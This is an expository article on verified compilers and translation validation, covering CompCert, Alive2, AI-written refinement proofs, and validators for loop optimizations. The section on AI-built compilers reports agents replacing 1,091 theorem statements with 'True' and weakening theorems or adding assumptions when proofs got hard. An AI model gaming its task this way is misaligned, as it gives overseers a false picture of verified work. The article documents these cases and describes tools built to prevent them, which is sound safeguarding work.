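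- **The last steps.** Unproved code prints the assembly as text, and the system's ordinary assembler and linker turn it into an executable file.
- **The proof assistant.** This means Rocq's core and a few axioms, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false.
- **The software that runs the compiler.** A tool converts CompCert from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, which has its own compiler and runtime system.
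- **The hardware and operating system.**

Agreement about the definition of C matters most to people who have proved something about their source code. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof, tried CompCert years ago and found that the kernel ran more slowly. The kernel's proofs also used a different proof assistant from CompCert's, with its own definition of C, and the team could not be certain that the two definitions agreed. Compiling with CompCert therefore would not have extended the proof from the source code to the machine code.

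Linking in code from another compiler also breaks the guarantee. Wang and colleagues found 35 test cases that gave different output because CompCert and GCC use different conventions for passing structures (groups of variables) to functions.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for errors that could lead to wrong code despite the proof. They examined the language definitions and how CompCert calls external algorithms such as the register allocator. In Rocq, a function always returns the same result for the same argument, and proofs may rely on that. An OCaml function, however, can keep hidden state and return different results for the same argument. A validator protects against a bad result, but the proof around it must not assume that repeated calls will return the same result.

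Axon's register allocator stored values in x18, a register that macOS reserves for itself on ARM processors. Axon's formal model describes the processor but not the operating system, so a correctness proof could easily have missed this bug, which ordinary testing caught. Runtime systems can also fail. jmason.ie (2026) links to a test that ran a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, which wrote past the end of a block of memory.

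The trusted base can be smaller than CompCert's. CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, and its proof covers every step from source text to machine-code bytes, including parsing and assembling. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's machine code. They still have to trust HOL4, the formal models of the processors and some code that connects programs to the operating system. Under the theorem, a compiled program may also stop early if it runs out of memory.

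### What random testing found

The three-year testing project that found more than 325 compiler bugs also shows where a proof helps. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe the project in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output, a single number calculated from the program's variables. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

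This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. Csmith therefore avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the 1999 C standard, partly by analyzing the code while generating it and partly by adding safety checks. It also keeps the result from depending on choices the standard leaves to the compiler, such as the order of evaluation.

Yang and colleagues reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Most made the compiler crash, but 29 of the GCC bugs and 66 of the LLVM bugs made it produce wrong code. They sorted the bugs by the part of the compiler responsible:

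| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the C program) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (general optimizations) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces code for one processor) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |

The most common cause was a faulty check of whether an optimization was safe. For example, GCC wrongly detected an overflow and replaced `(x / -1) != 1` with 0 (false), even though the expression is true when x = 0.

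CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. One version compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0, although the comparison is always true because the right side is always 0 or 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end. Two more came from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly, which did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist on the real processor, but the assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

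Using Csmith, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimizations. By early 2011, after CompCert's developers had fixed the front end, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no wrong-code bugs anywhere in the development version. Comparing CompCert with GCC and LLVM is somewhat unfair, because they optimize much more heavily and so have more opportunities for error, but Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM even with optimization switched off. The CompCert results don't cover floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, which Csmith did not test.

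Tests of Axon fifteen years later also found errors outside the proof. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, ran random sequences of instructions on a real processor and compared the results with Axon's formal definition of assembly. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. After five repairs to the definition and the code that prints assembly, the next 4,600 sequences passed. The tests used many extreme values, so ordinary programs would probably have failed far less often. Still, some errors were basic. The definition compared floating-point numbers as if their bits represented integers, which reversed the order of negative numbers and made −1.0 less than −2.0. Axon's proofs were valid, but they relied on this incorrect definition.

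### Verified compilers written with AI

AI has sharply reduced the time these proofs take. An AI agent supervised by one person wrote all the code and proofs for Axon's first version in 34 days. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how an AI agent proved one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs, correct. The agent produced about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, using as a template the proof of a similar pass that had taken human experts several months.

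The largest of these projects is CompCert4Lean, the Lean version of CompCert. One expert directed many AI agents working in parallel, and they finished in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages contained technical direction. Wang and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the main theorem. It added three optimizations with proofs, including loop unrolling and simple instruction scheduling. On the 29 test programs, running time was 11.7% lower than with the original CompCert, which is more than half of GCC's advantage over CompCert. However, compilation took twice as long, and Astra had tuned its changes on those same programs.

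When agents write the proofs, somebody still has to check what they have proved. In the first audit of CompCert4Lean, reviewing agents found that 1,091 theorem statements had become just "True", which is trivial to prove. The files had compiled without errors. While building Axon, Rinard saw the agent weaken theorems or add assumptions when a proof became difficult. A proof assistant cannot catch these changes, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid.

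Wang and colleagues repeated their audits until no critical problems remained, then compared the Lean compiler with the original. For each of 18,807 programs compiled at the main optimization level, the two compilers produced identical RTL after all nine stages the team checked. This is strong evidence that the optimizations match, but the comparison did not test the Lean definitions of C and assembly, for which the team relied on the audits.

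## Checking each compilation separately

GCC and LLVM compile most of the world's C and C++ code, and neither has a correctness proof like CompCert's. Translation validation leaves the compiler unchanged and checks the output of each compilation. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the method in 1998 for a compiler that produced C from Signal, a language for control systems that react to a stream of inputs. Necula notes that this compiler did not optimize.

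A validator needs a common mathematical framework for the source and target, a definition of refinement, and an automatic method of proof. The proof method is the hardest part because a validator has to find a new relation for every program, while the author of a verified compiler works out one general simulation argument for each pass.

### A validator for GCC

Necula's validator found these relations for GCC without changes to the compiler. GCC can write out its intermediate code after each pass, and the validator compared each version with the one before. It treated two versions as equivalent if they made the same function calls in the same order, with the same arguments and memory contents, and returned the same result.

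The validator first runs each stretch of branch-free code with symbols in place of input values, as Tristan and Leroy later did for instruction scheduling. If the compiler has only renamed temporary variables or reordered independent instructions, both versions give the same formulas.

Next, the validator walks through both programs and matches their branches. For each branch in the source, it decides whether the compiler kept the branch, swapped its two sides, or removed it because the condition always has the same value. It guesses from several clues, such as whether the code after the branch calls the same functions and whether the instructions still have the serial numbers GCC gave them. Each guess adds an equation to prove, for example that the two branch conditions are equal. A wrong guess leads to an equation that the validator cannot prove, so it doesn't cause the validator to accept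 a wrong translation.

Finally, the validator solves the equations, mostly with ordinary algebra. It begins at the return statements, where the two results must be equal, and works backward. If the source returns i and the target returns r, then i = r must hold at the return, and the validator works out what must hold earlier for that to be true. The solved equations form the table that makes up the simulation relation.

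The method relies on two assumptions. Every branch in the target must correspond to a branch in the source, and the relation may contain only equalities between source and target values. One of GCC's four kinds of loop unrolling violates the first assumption. The second excludes, for example, the optimization of the unsigned 4·i loop, because it is correct only if n < 2³⁰ and Necula's relations cannot contain inequalities.

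The validator had about 10,500 lines of code, roughly the size of one GCC pass, and checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. Necula ran it while compiling the Linux kernel and GCC's own source code. In separate tests on an older version of GCC, the validator detected two known bugs, one in register allocation and one in loop unrolling.

### Undecidability and false alarms

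No validator can give the right answer for every pair of programs. Take any program P that reads no input and prints nothing, and ask whether the second of these programs refines the first:

```
return 1;
```

```
run P; return 1;
```

The answer is yes if P eventually stops and no if P runs forever, because the first program always returns. A perfect validator could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could go through all their states, but a single kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different values.

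Every validator therefore has to miss some errors, reject some correct translations, or sometimes give no answer. Necula's validator rejected some correct translations. It failed to solve only 0.01% of its equations for instruction scheduling, but 3.5% for the pass that reuses earlier results. Checking one pass over GCC's source code typically produced about 1.6 million equations, so 3.5% is about 56,000 unsolved equations. Necula suspected that many of these came from wrong guesses about branches, since one wrong guess can produce a series of false equations.

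For some optimizations, about one function in ten raised a false alarm. At that rate, someone would have to review nearly 600 of GCC's 5,909 functions. Even in a 100-line program, the alarm for the known loop-unrolling bug came with three false ones. A developer looking for compiler bugs can spend a long time ruling out false alarms.

### The case for validating large compilers

John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, argued in *Some Goals for High-impact Verified Compiler Research* that nobody will ever verify GCC or LLVM once and for all. These compilers mostly manipulate linked data structures whose rules are intricate and poorly documented. They contain hundreds or thousands of analyses and transformations, which developers have intertwined for speed. Because they are mostly written in unsafe languages, a proof would first have to show that the compiler doesn't corrupt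 its own memory. For some of their algorithms, such as register allocation, checking each result seems fundamentally easier than proving the algorithm correct. The code also changes quickly, so every release would need a new proof.

The effort needed to prove a compiler correct is a weaker reason to check each compilation separately now that AI agents have rebuilt CompCert's proofs in about six weeks. But LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++ by 2021, and hundreds of people contribute to it. A validator depends mainly on the definition of the intermediate language, which changes much less than the optimizer's code.

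Regehr wanted programmers to turn on validation with a single compiler option. He expected it to be more than ten times slower than ordinary compilation, and suggested caching results because most code doesn't change between compilations. He wrote that he had no plans to work on translation validation beyond some earlier projects, but he later co-created Alive2, the leading validator for LLVM.

### Alive2 and poison values

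Compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift can all translate programs into LLVM's intermediate language, LLVM IR, so one validator can check optimizations for all of them. Alive2, one such validator, compares a function before and after optimization. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it either proves that the optimized version refines the original or gives inputs for which it does not.

LLVM IR has a milder form of undefined behavior called poison, a special value that marks a result as meaningless. For example, a compiler can flag an addition as never overflowing, and if it overflows anyway, the result is poison. Arithmetic on poison gives poison. The program's behavior becomes undefined only if it uses poison where it needs a real value, such as in the condition of a branch.

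This gives the compiler more freedom. It can move a flagged addition out of a loop that may never run, because an overflow has no effect if nothing uses the result. It can't do the same with a division whose divisor might be zero, because dividing by zero is immediately undefined behavior.

For a function that only computes a value, refinement now has three rules, which must hold for every input:

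- If the source has immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return anything, but it may not have immediate undefined behavior.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) represents each value as a pair of formulas for an SMT solver, one for the number and one for whether it is poison. Suppose an optimizer replaces the test `x + 1 > x` with "true", where x is an 8-bit signed integer and the addition carries the no-overflow flag. The largest such integer is 127, so the source is poison exactly when x = 127. The target is always true and never poison. The solver looks for an x for which the source is not poison but the target is poison or gives a different answer. None exists, so the optimization is correct. Without the flag, the addition wraps around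 and the source is never poison. The solver then finds x = 127, where the source compares −128 with 127 and returns false while the target returns true.

Another special value, undef, can stand for a different number each time the program uses it. If x is undef, 2·x is always even, but x + x can be odd, so replacing 2·x with x + x adds a behavior. Many LLVM bugs arose because developers forgot about undef or poison, and LLVM's developers are now removing undef from the language.

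Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs, of which developers had fixed 28 by publication. Some were ordinary mistakes, but others came from disagreements about what the language means. LLVM's `select` instruction chooses between two values depending on a condition, and the reference manual was vague about how the instruction treats poison. At least five rules were possible, and different parts of LLVM followed different ones. Each optimization could be correct under its own rule, but together they produced wrong code in real programs. To fix this, the team had to get LLVM's developers to agree on one rule. They also contributed eight changes to the reference manual.

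Alive2 checks only the optimizations within LLVM IR. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends the approach to the next stage, which translates the optimized code into instructions for 64-bit ARM processors.

### What Alive2 misses

Alive2's developers aimed for no false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and ignores runs that need more iterations. The unsigned 4·i loop would pass this check because the original loop has to run at least 2³⁰ iterations, or about a billion, before the optimized version can give a different answer, and that is far beyond any practical unrolling limit.

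It also works with one integer size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers does not show that the same optimization is correct for 64-bit integers.

The solver can also run out of time. It turns arithmetic into a large circuit that operates on individual bits, which hides simple algebraic facts. For example, if x / y rounds down, then (x / y) · y is never more than x. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Alive2 to try to prove this for unsigned 32-bit integers, and it had not finished after two hours. More time often doesn't help. When Lopes and colleagues raised the limit from one minute to five, they got less than 5% more results.

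### Proofs written by a language model

A language model can also write the proof, and a proof assistant can check it. Nobody has to trust the model, because an invalid proof fails the check. The tool still has to prevent the model from changing what it is supposed to prove. Agents made such changes while building Axon.

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which does this for LLVM in Lean. An ordinary program, not a language model, writes the theorem that the target refines the source, along with a scaffold that divides the proof into cases according to where undefined behavior or poison can occur. The scaffold automatically handles most cases in which the source has no ordinary result. In the remaining cases it leaves holes, each labeled with the exact statement that needs a proof. One hole might require a proof that the two programs return the same value, and another a proof that the target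 never divides by zero.

The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fills the holes and uses Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. Trivet accepts the result only if the proof passes Lean's core checker, has no remaining holes, and uses only Lean's standard axioms, and if the theorem and both programs are unchanged.

In one example, the source divides n by a, then divides the result by b by repeated subtraction:

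```
x = n / a; q = 0;
while (x >= b) { x = x - b; q = q + 1; }
return q;
```

The target has no loop:

```
return n / (a*b);
```

The programs assume that a · b is not zero and does not overflow. For this kind of proof, the scaffold also has a hole for the loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the loop's test. The model supplied this one, in which all divisions round down:

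q + x / b = n / (a · b)

q counts the subtractions so far, and x / b is the number left. With n = 47, a = 3 and b = 4, x starts at 15 and q at 0. The left side is 0 + 3, then 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, while the right side is always 3. When the loop ends, x is less than b, so x / b is 0 and q is the target's answer. Necula's validator could not have matched these programs, because the loop's branch disappears from the target even though its condition changes during the run.

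While the model works on the proof, Trivet also prompts it for a counterexample. The model only has to suggest an integer size and some inputs. Trivet turns these into a proof that the translation is wrong, which Lean checks by running both programs on those inputs.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations from LLVM, half of them correct and half wrong. These are the results for the 120 without loops:

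| Transformations | Alive2 | Trivet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 correct, one integer size, easy for Alive2 | 15 proved, under 1 s each | 15 proved, median 463 s |
| 15 correct, one integer size, hard for Alive2 | 5 proved, median 941 s | 15 proved, median 492 s |
| 30 correct, general integer size | not supported | 30 proved, median 614 s |
| 30 wrong, one integer size | 29 refuted, median 0.1 s | 30 refuted, median 46 s |
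| 30 wrong, general integer size | not supported | 30 refuted, median 56 s |

The team chose the hard cases because Alive2 performs poorly on them, so the table does not show how often Alive2 fails in ordinary use. On easy cases, Alive2 is hundreds of times faster.

Trivet also proved all 14 correct transformations with loops and refuted 13 of the 14 wrong ones, which brings its total to 147 of 148. In the case it could not settle, the source uses a loop to add x to a total n times, and the target computes x · n instead. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never runs and the source returns 0, but the target multiplies poison by 0 and returns poison. The model had five attempts to find a counterexample and missed this one.

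Without the scaffold, the model proved 47 of the 60 correct transformations that have no loops, at an average cost of $13.23 each. The scaffold cut the average for those 47 to $1.47. Trivet handles only integers, not memory or floating-point numbers, and its loop proofs cover only cases where the source has one simple loop and the target has none.

### Translating C to Rust

Companies and governments want to move old C code to Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Language models can translate the code, but they may restructure it in ways that no validator is designed to handle. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) introduces R2C2, a tool for checking such translations. Because C and Rust have no formal definitions that describe behavior in the same terms, R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM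 IR. An AI agent then writes a refinement proof in Rocq.

One of their examples checks whether a list contains duplicates. Both the C and Rust versions copy the list, sort it and compare neighboring elements. The C version uses a plain array and an index i. The Rust version slides a two-element window along a Vec, a structure that holds a pointer to the data, a length and a capacity. The relation requires the array and the Vec to represent the same list, and the window to start at position i − 1 when the C program is at position i. Kim and colleagues proved in advance the parts of the argument that are the same for every translation, so the agent has to prove only what is specific to these two functions.

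Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, into Rust. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct. It failed on seven because they used features it does not support, and it reported counterexamples for the other 26, three of which were real errors. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so it treats a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having length 3. The Rust version goes through the whole string and crashes. The other two translations behave differently from the C programs only when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many people would accept them.

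The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms, caused by comparing the programs after compilation. In one, the C program adds 1 to the largest signed integer. This is undefined in C, so the Rust version may do anything, including crash. But the C compiler had turned the addition into one that wraps around, so the compiled C program had a definite behavior, which the compiled Rust did not match.

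R2C2 settled 512 translations, taking an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 each. The medians were lower, at 13.0 minutes and $1.09, because a few programs took much more time and money. The most expensive had three nested loops and took 5.6 hours and $44.31. Larger programs also take longer. R2C2 took 12.6 and 7.0 hours to validate the functions for reading and writing files in a 312-line image library.

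The trusted base includes Rocq's core, the definition of LLVM IR and the team's descriptions of library functions. Applying the result to the original C and the final Rust executable also requires trusting the compilers. Kim and colleagues also decided by hand which inputs each program has to handle.

### Smart contracts and readable specifications

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Most programmers write them in Solidity, and a compiler translates this into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs. Contracts are well suited to individual proofs because they are small, can control a lot of money, and keep the same bytecode once they are on the blockchain.

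Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, built EquiVM, a system for proving in Lean that bytecode refines a readable specification. The specifications are in Stele, a language similar to Solidity but with numbers of unlimited size, so any overflow has to be explicit. An agent completes a draft specification generated from the contract's source code, compares it with the bytecode on thousands of random inputs, and then proves refinement. If the specification is wrong, the proof may fail, but it cannot establish anything false about the bytecode.

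A proof from the specification of a simple token contract shows that the total supply always equals the sum of all balances. Because the bytecode refines the specification, the same theorem holds for the bytecode.

AI agents proved 35 real contracts, with 11,146 lines of source code in all. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the work on the nine most challenging, for which the agents used GPT-6 Astra:

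| Contract | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Human prompts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 74 | 19,879 | 2 | 6 |
| LlamaLend Vault | 615 | 38,126 | 1 | 9 |
| Morpho Blue | 728 | 84,090 | 1 | 14 |
| Safe | 546 | 58,986 | 2 | 18 |
| Ethereum Attestation Service | 854 | 79,681 | 2 | 22 |
| Comet | 1,317 | 155,651 | 6 | 26 |
| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 1,884 | 145,336 | 1 | 27 |
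| Uniswap v3 Pool | 1,684 | 162,053 | 1 | 30 |
| MetaMorpho | 1,429 | 199,933 | 5 | 35 |

The prompt counts include the initial instruction, so four contracts needed no further help. Writing the specifications took another one to five hours for each of the seven contracts where the team measured it. The evaluation used two $200-a-month subscriptions and was completed within one month.

Proofs can also be adapted when a contract or its compilation changes. When the source code of Safe, a digital wallet, changed slightly, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours from one prompt. Adapting the proof to the Solidity compiler's other translation route, which rearranges the code much more, took 11 hours and 14 prompts.

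The refinement relation compares the final accounts, the returned data and whether the call succeeded. It ignores event logs, error messages and gas, the fee that Ethereum charges for each instruction. Runs that use up their gas are exempt, and four of the nine theorems have extra conditions. For example, Comet's theorem applies only to calls that start with less than about 9 × 10¹⁵ units of gas, which is far above the limit for a whole block of transactions (less than 10⁹).

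The trusted base consists mainly of the formal definition of the EVM, Lean's core and three standard axioms. Some calculations are too large for Lean's core, so Lean compiles and runs them separately and accepts the result. Lean's compiler must therefore also be correct. The EVM definition initially had a bug that made large memory reads return nothing, which blocked two of the proofs until the team fixed it.

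### Correspondences that no fixed algorithm would find

Necula's validator could check a translation only if its rules could match the branches and variables of the two programs. A new kind of optimization could require new rules or help from the compiler. With a language model and a proof assistant, the correspondence between the programs can be anything the proof assistant's logic can express. The model can write a new invariant for a single pair of programs without any change to the checker.

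The search can still fail on a correct translation because equivalence is undecidable, so a failed search is weak evidence that the translation is wrong. Trivet and R2C2 therefore look for counterexamples too. These proofs are still too slow for everyday compilation. Trivet takes an average of 684 seconds on a correct transformation without loops. At that rate, checking GCC's 5,909 functions one after another would take about 47 days, even if none of them had loops. A slow proof is more practical for showing that an optimization rule is correct for every integer size, because developers need it only once.

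The readable program can also be written after the compiled one. Five of the nine contracts in the table were already running on Ethereum when the agents wrote specifications for them. The agents' access to the original source code made the specifications much easier to write, but the finished proofs do not depend on that code or on the compiler that translated it.

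## Optimizations that defeat step-by-step matching

A simulation relation compares two programs at matching points, usually the heads of their loops. Some optimizations leave no such points. *VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) therefore separates optimizations that preserve a program's structure from those that modify it. It doesn't strictly define the two classes, but the rough test is whether every loop still has a point where the relevant variables in the two programs correspond.

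The optimized 4·i loop passes this test, and so does loop unrolling, in which one iteration of the target does the work of several iterations of the source. In an example from Zuck and colleagues, the source fills an array one element per iteration. The target first fills any leftover elements, then fills three per iteration. If the relation also states that the number of elements still to fill is divisible by 3, each iteration of the target matches three iterations of the source. When validators checked this kind of unrolling in the Trimaran compiler, one check failed because the target could crash where the source would not.

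Other loop optimizations do not preserve structure. Interchange swaps an inner loop with an outer one, and reversal runs a loop backward. Tiling works through a large array in small blocks, fusion merges two loops, and distribution splits one loop into two. These changes make numerical programs much faster. The three optimizations in Rinard's comparison of checking with proving all preserve structure, so its figures do not apply to these loop optimizations.

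### Swapping two loops

C stores each row of a two-dimensional array in adjacent memory locations, and processors read adjacent locations fastest. A compiler may therefore turn a loop that works down the columns (left) into one that works along the rows (right):

```
for (j = 1; j <= 2; j++)        for (i = 1; i <= 2; i++)
  for (i = 1; i <= 2; i++)        for (j = 1; j <= 2; j++)
    A[i][j] = 10*i + j;             A[i][j] = 10*i + j;
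```

The source visits A[1][1], A[2][1], A[1][2] and A[2][2], in that order. The target visits A[1][1], A[1][2], A[2][1] and A[2][2]. If the array starts with zeros, its two rows contain these values after each assignment:

| Assignments | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 0 / 0, 0 | 11, 0 / 0, 0 |
| 2 | 11, 0 / 21, 0 | 11, 12 / 0, 0 |
| 3 | 11, 12 / 21, 0 | 11, 12 / 21, 0 |
| 4 | 11, 12 / 21, 22 | 11, 12 / 21, 22 |

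The memories differ halfway through, when both outer loops have completed one iteration. On an array this small, they agree again one assignment before the end. On a 1,000-by-1,000 array, the same two loops make a million assignments, and the memories differ from the second assignment until the second-to-last.

No equation such as "the two arrays are equal" can therefore hold at the loop heads. In principle, a relation could still describe exactly which columns the source has filled, which rows the target has filled, and with what values. But stating that relation amounts to working out each program's result separately, and a validator that looks for simple equations will not find it.

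Interchange is not always correct. Suppose A has a border of zeros and the assignment is `A[i][j] = A[i+1][j-1] + 1`, so each element depends on the one below and to the left. The source sets A[2][1] to 1 before computing A[1][2], which becomes 2. The target computes A[1][2] first, using the old 0 in A[2][1], and stores 1. The final memories differ, so the compiler must not interchange these loops.

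### Checking that reordered iterations commute

Zuck and colleagues replace the comparison of states with a rule about order. Let F map each iteration of the target to the source iteration that does the same work, and let B(a) be the loop body as it runs in source iteration a. The permutation rule has three conditions:

1. Every source iteration is F of some target iteration, so nothing goes missing.
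2. Different target iterations have different values of F, so nothing runs twice.
3. If the source runs a before b and the target runs b before a, then B(a) followed by B(b) has the same effect as B(b) followed by B(a).

The rule works because a finite number of swaps between neighboring iterations can turn the source order into the target order. Each swap is made only when the two neighbors are in the wrong order for the target. The target therefore reverses that pair, so by the third condition the swap leaves the result unchanged.

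For interchange, a solver can check the third condition for arrays of every size at once. Iteration (i, j) runs before (i′, j′) in the source but after it in the target exactly when j < j′ and i > i′. In the faulty example, the later iteration in the source reads A[i′+1][j′−1], which the earlier one wrote if i = i′ + 1 and j = j′ − 1. The solver can satisfy all these constraints with i = 2, j = 1, i′ = 1 and j′ = 2, so the validator rejects the swap.

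Goldberg's *Translation Validation of Loop Optimizations and Software Pipelining in the TVOC Framework* works through an example of a legal loop interchange, in which each element depends on the one directly above it. Two iterations can interfere only if their column indices, j and j′, are equal. The target program reverses the order of two iterations only when j < j′, so no reversed pair interferes and the interchange is correct.

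The validator also needs F. TVOC, the tool that Goldberg describes, reads it from a file in which Intel's Open Research Compiler lists the loop optimizations it has applied. For compilers that supply no such list, TVOC guesses F. It doesn't rely on the list or the guess being correct, because it checks that the target is the source reordered according to F.

The rule covers only reordering. If a compiler replaces a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2, the target has no iterations for F to map. Zuck and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores overflow, division by zero and out-of-bounds array accesses, so it can accept some wrong translations as well as reject some correct ones.

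### Software pipelining

Like instruction scheduling, software pipelining gives the processor something to do while it waits for memory. It starts one iteration of a loop before the previous one has finished. This loop adds 5 to each element of a and stores the result in b:

```
i = 0;
while (i < n) { x = a[i]; b[i] = x + 5; i = i + 1; }
```

If n is at least 1, the compiler can fetch each element one turn early:

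```
i = 0;
x = a[i];                                        // P
while (i < n-1) {
  y = a[i+1]; b[i] = x + 5; x = y; i = i + 1;    // S
}
b[i] = x + 5; i = i + 1;                         // E
```

P is the prologue, S the kernel and E the epilogue. Each pass through the kernel finishes one iteration of the original loop and begins the next. The permutation rule does not apply because the compiler has interleaved parts of iterations instead of reordering whole ones.

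In 2002, Raya Leviathan and Pnueli, in *Validating Software Pipelining Optimizations*, built a prototype that validated such loops with a simulation relation. Goldberg, who worked with Pnueli on TVOC, calls the method fairly complicated. Tristan and Leroy (2010), in *A simple, verified validator for software pipelining*, found a much simpler test. With B for the body of the original loop, the validator has to check only two equivalences for this example:

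- B has the same effect as P; E.
- E; B has the same effect as S; E.

Neither equivalence contains a loop, so the validator can run both sides on symbols and compare the results. The rest of the proof is by induction on n. The first equivalence covers n = 1. If n copies of B have the same effect as P followed by n − 1 copies of S and one E, then adding another B puts it right after the E. The second equivalence allows E; B to be replaced with S; E. The result is P followed by n copies of S and one E, which is what the pipelined program does for n + 1.

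The second equivalence holds only if `a` and `b` do not overlap. `E; B` writes `b[i]` before it reads `a[i+1]`, while `S; E` reads `a[i+1]` first. If `b[i]` and `a[i+1]` were the same memory location, the results would differ and the validator would reject the translation.

In general, P and E together may perform several iterations of the original loop, and so may each turn of S. The original loop must then run a suitable number of times, so the compiler adds a test and some leftover iterations to ensure this. The test can reject a correct pipeline, though Goldberg reports that, according to Tristan and Leroy, such cases don't arise in practice.

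### Vectorization

Many processors have instructions that perform the same operation on several numbers at once. Vectorization rewrites a loop to use them, so one iteration of the target loop might handle four elements. Simulation can treat this like unrolling, by matching one target iteration to four source iterations.

Processing elements in groups is unsafe when one element depends on another in the same group. Take the loop body `a[i] = a[i-3] + 5`, with an array of zeros and i starting at 3. The source sets a[3], a[4] and a[5] to 5, then sets a[6] to a[3] + 5 = 10. A target that handles four elements at once reads a[3] before updating it, so it sets a[6] to 5. Groups of three would be safe because each element depends only on the one three positions earlier, which is outside its group.

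A loop that adds up numbers needs a less obvious relation. The vectorized version of Leroy's multiply-and-add loop keeps four running totals, and after each of its iterations the source's total equals the sum of the four. This holds for machine integers, even with wraparound, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result. It can fail for floating-point numbers, which most numerical programs use, because the order can change their sum.

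### Polyhedral compilation

A compiler may combine several loop changes, and writing a rule for each combination would be impractical. The polyhedral model handles them uniformly for nested loops whose bounds and array positions are simple linear expressions, such as 2i + j + 1. *Tadashi* (2024) uses the model to let AI generate code with guaranteed correctness. It describes the model's main idea as separating the statements a loop executes from the order in which it executes them. Each execution of a statement is a point with whole-number coordinates. A schedule gives each point a timestamp, which is a list of numbers, and the program runs the points in dictionary order of their timestamps. The compiler optimizes the program by changing the schedule.

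Li, Liang and Feng, in *Verified Validation for Affine Scheduling in Polyhedral Compilation*, give the example of a program that computes how pairs of columns in a data table vary together. For each pair of columns j₁ and j₂, the source multiplies the two entries in each row i and adds the product to a total. It then copies the total to a mirror-image position before moving to the next pair. Pluto, a polyhedral compiler, gives each addition the timestamp (0, i, j₁, j₂) and each copy the timestamp (1, j₁, j₂), so the new program goes through the table row by row, updates every total at each row, and makes all the copies at the end. For a table with 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns, the new program ran about four times as fast as the source.

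Bernstein's conditions allow two executions to be swapped if neither writes to a location that the other reads or writes. The validator looks for a pair that the new schedule reverses and that violates these conditions. Here the additions to each total still happen in order of i, and every copy still comes after the additions it depends on, so the new schedule is legal.

Bernstein's conditions are stricter than the permutation rule. Adding 3 to a total and adding 4 to it give the same result in either order, but both additions write to the total, so swapping them violates Bernstein's conditions. But the validator can check these conditions using only the locations each statement reads and writes, not what it computes.

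Li and colleagues proved their validator correct in Rocq and ran it on Pluto's 62 test cases, where it proved every schedule correct. The validator checks only the change of schedule, but a compiler must also translate loops into the polyhedral model and back. Courant and Leroy (2021), in *Verified Code Generation for the Polyhedral Model*, proved correct a translator from the model back to loops. They consider the scheduling step a good fit for validation, because compilers choose schedules by rules of thumb while the dependences are easy to check.

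Other validators handle more specialized cases. The tool in *On the Verification of Polyhedral Program Transformations* accepts tiles of unusual shapes, such as hexagons, and reports which dependences an illegal tiling would break. Clément and Cohen, in *End-to-End Translation Validation for the Halide Language*, validate programs in Halide, a language for computations on images and other arrays. Their compiler labels each assignment in the target with the element of the specification that it computes, so the validator can check each one against that element's definition, however the compiler orders the assignments.

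### Rewriting both programs into one form

A validator can also ignore the steps and compare formulas for the results. Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett (2011), in *Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM*, start with two short programs:

```
x1 = 3 + 3;             y1 = a * 6;
x2 = a * x1;            y2 = y1 << 1;
x3 = x2 + x2;
```

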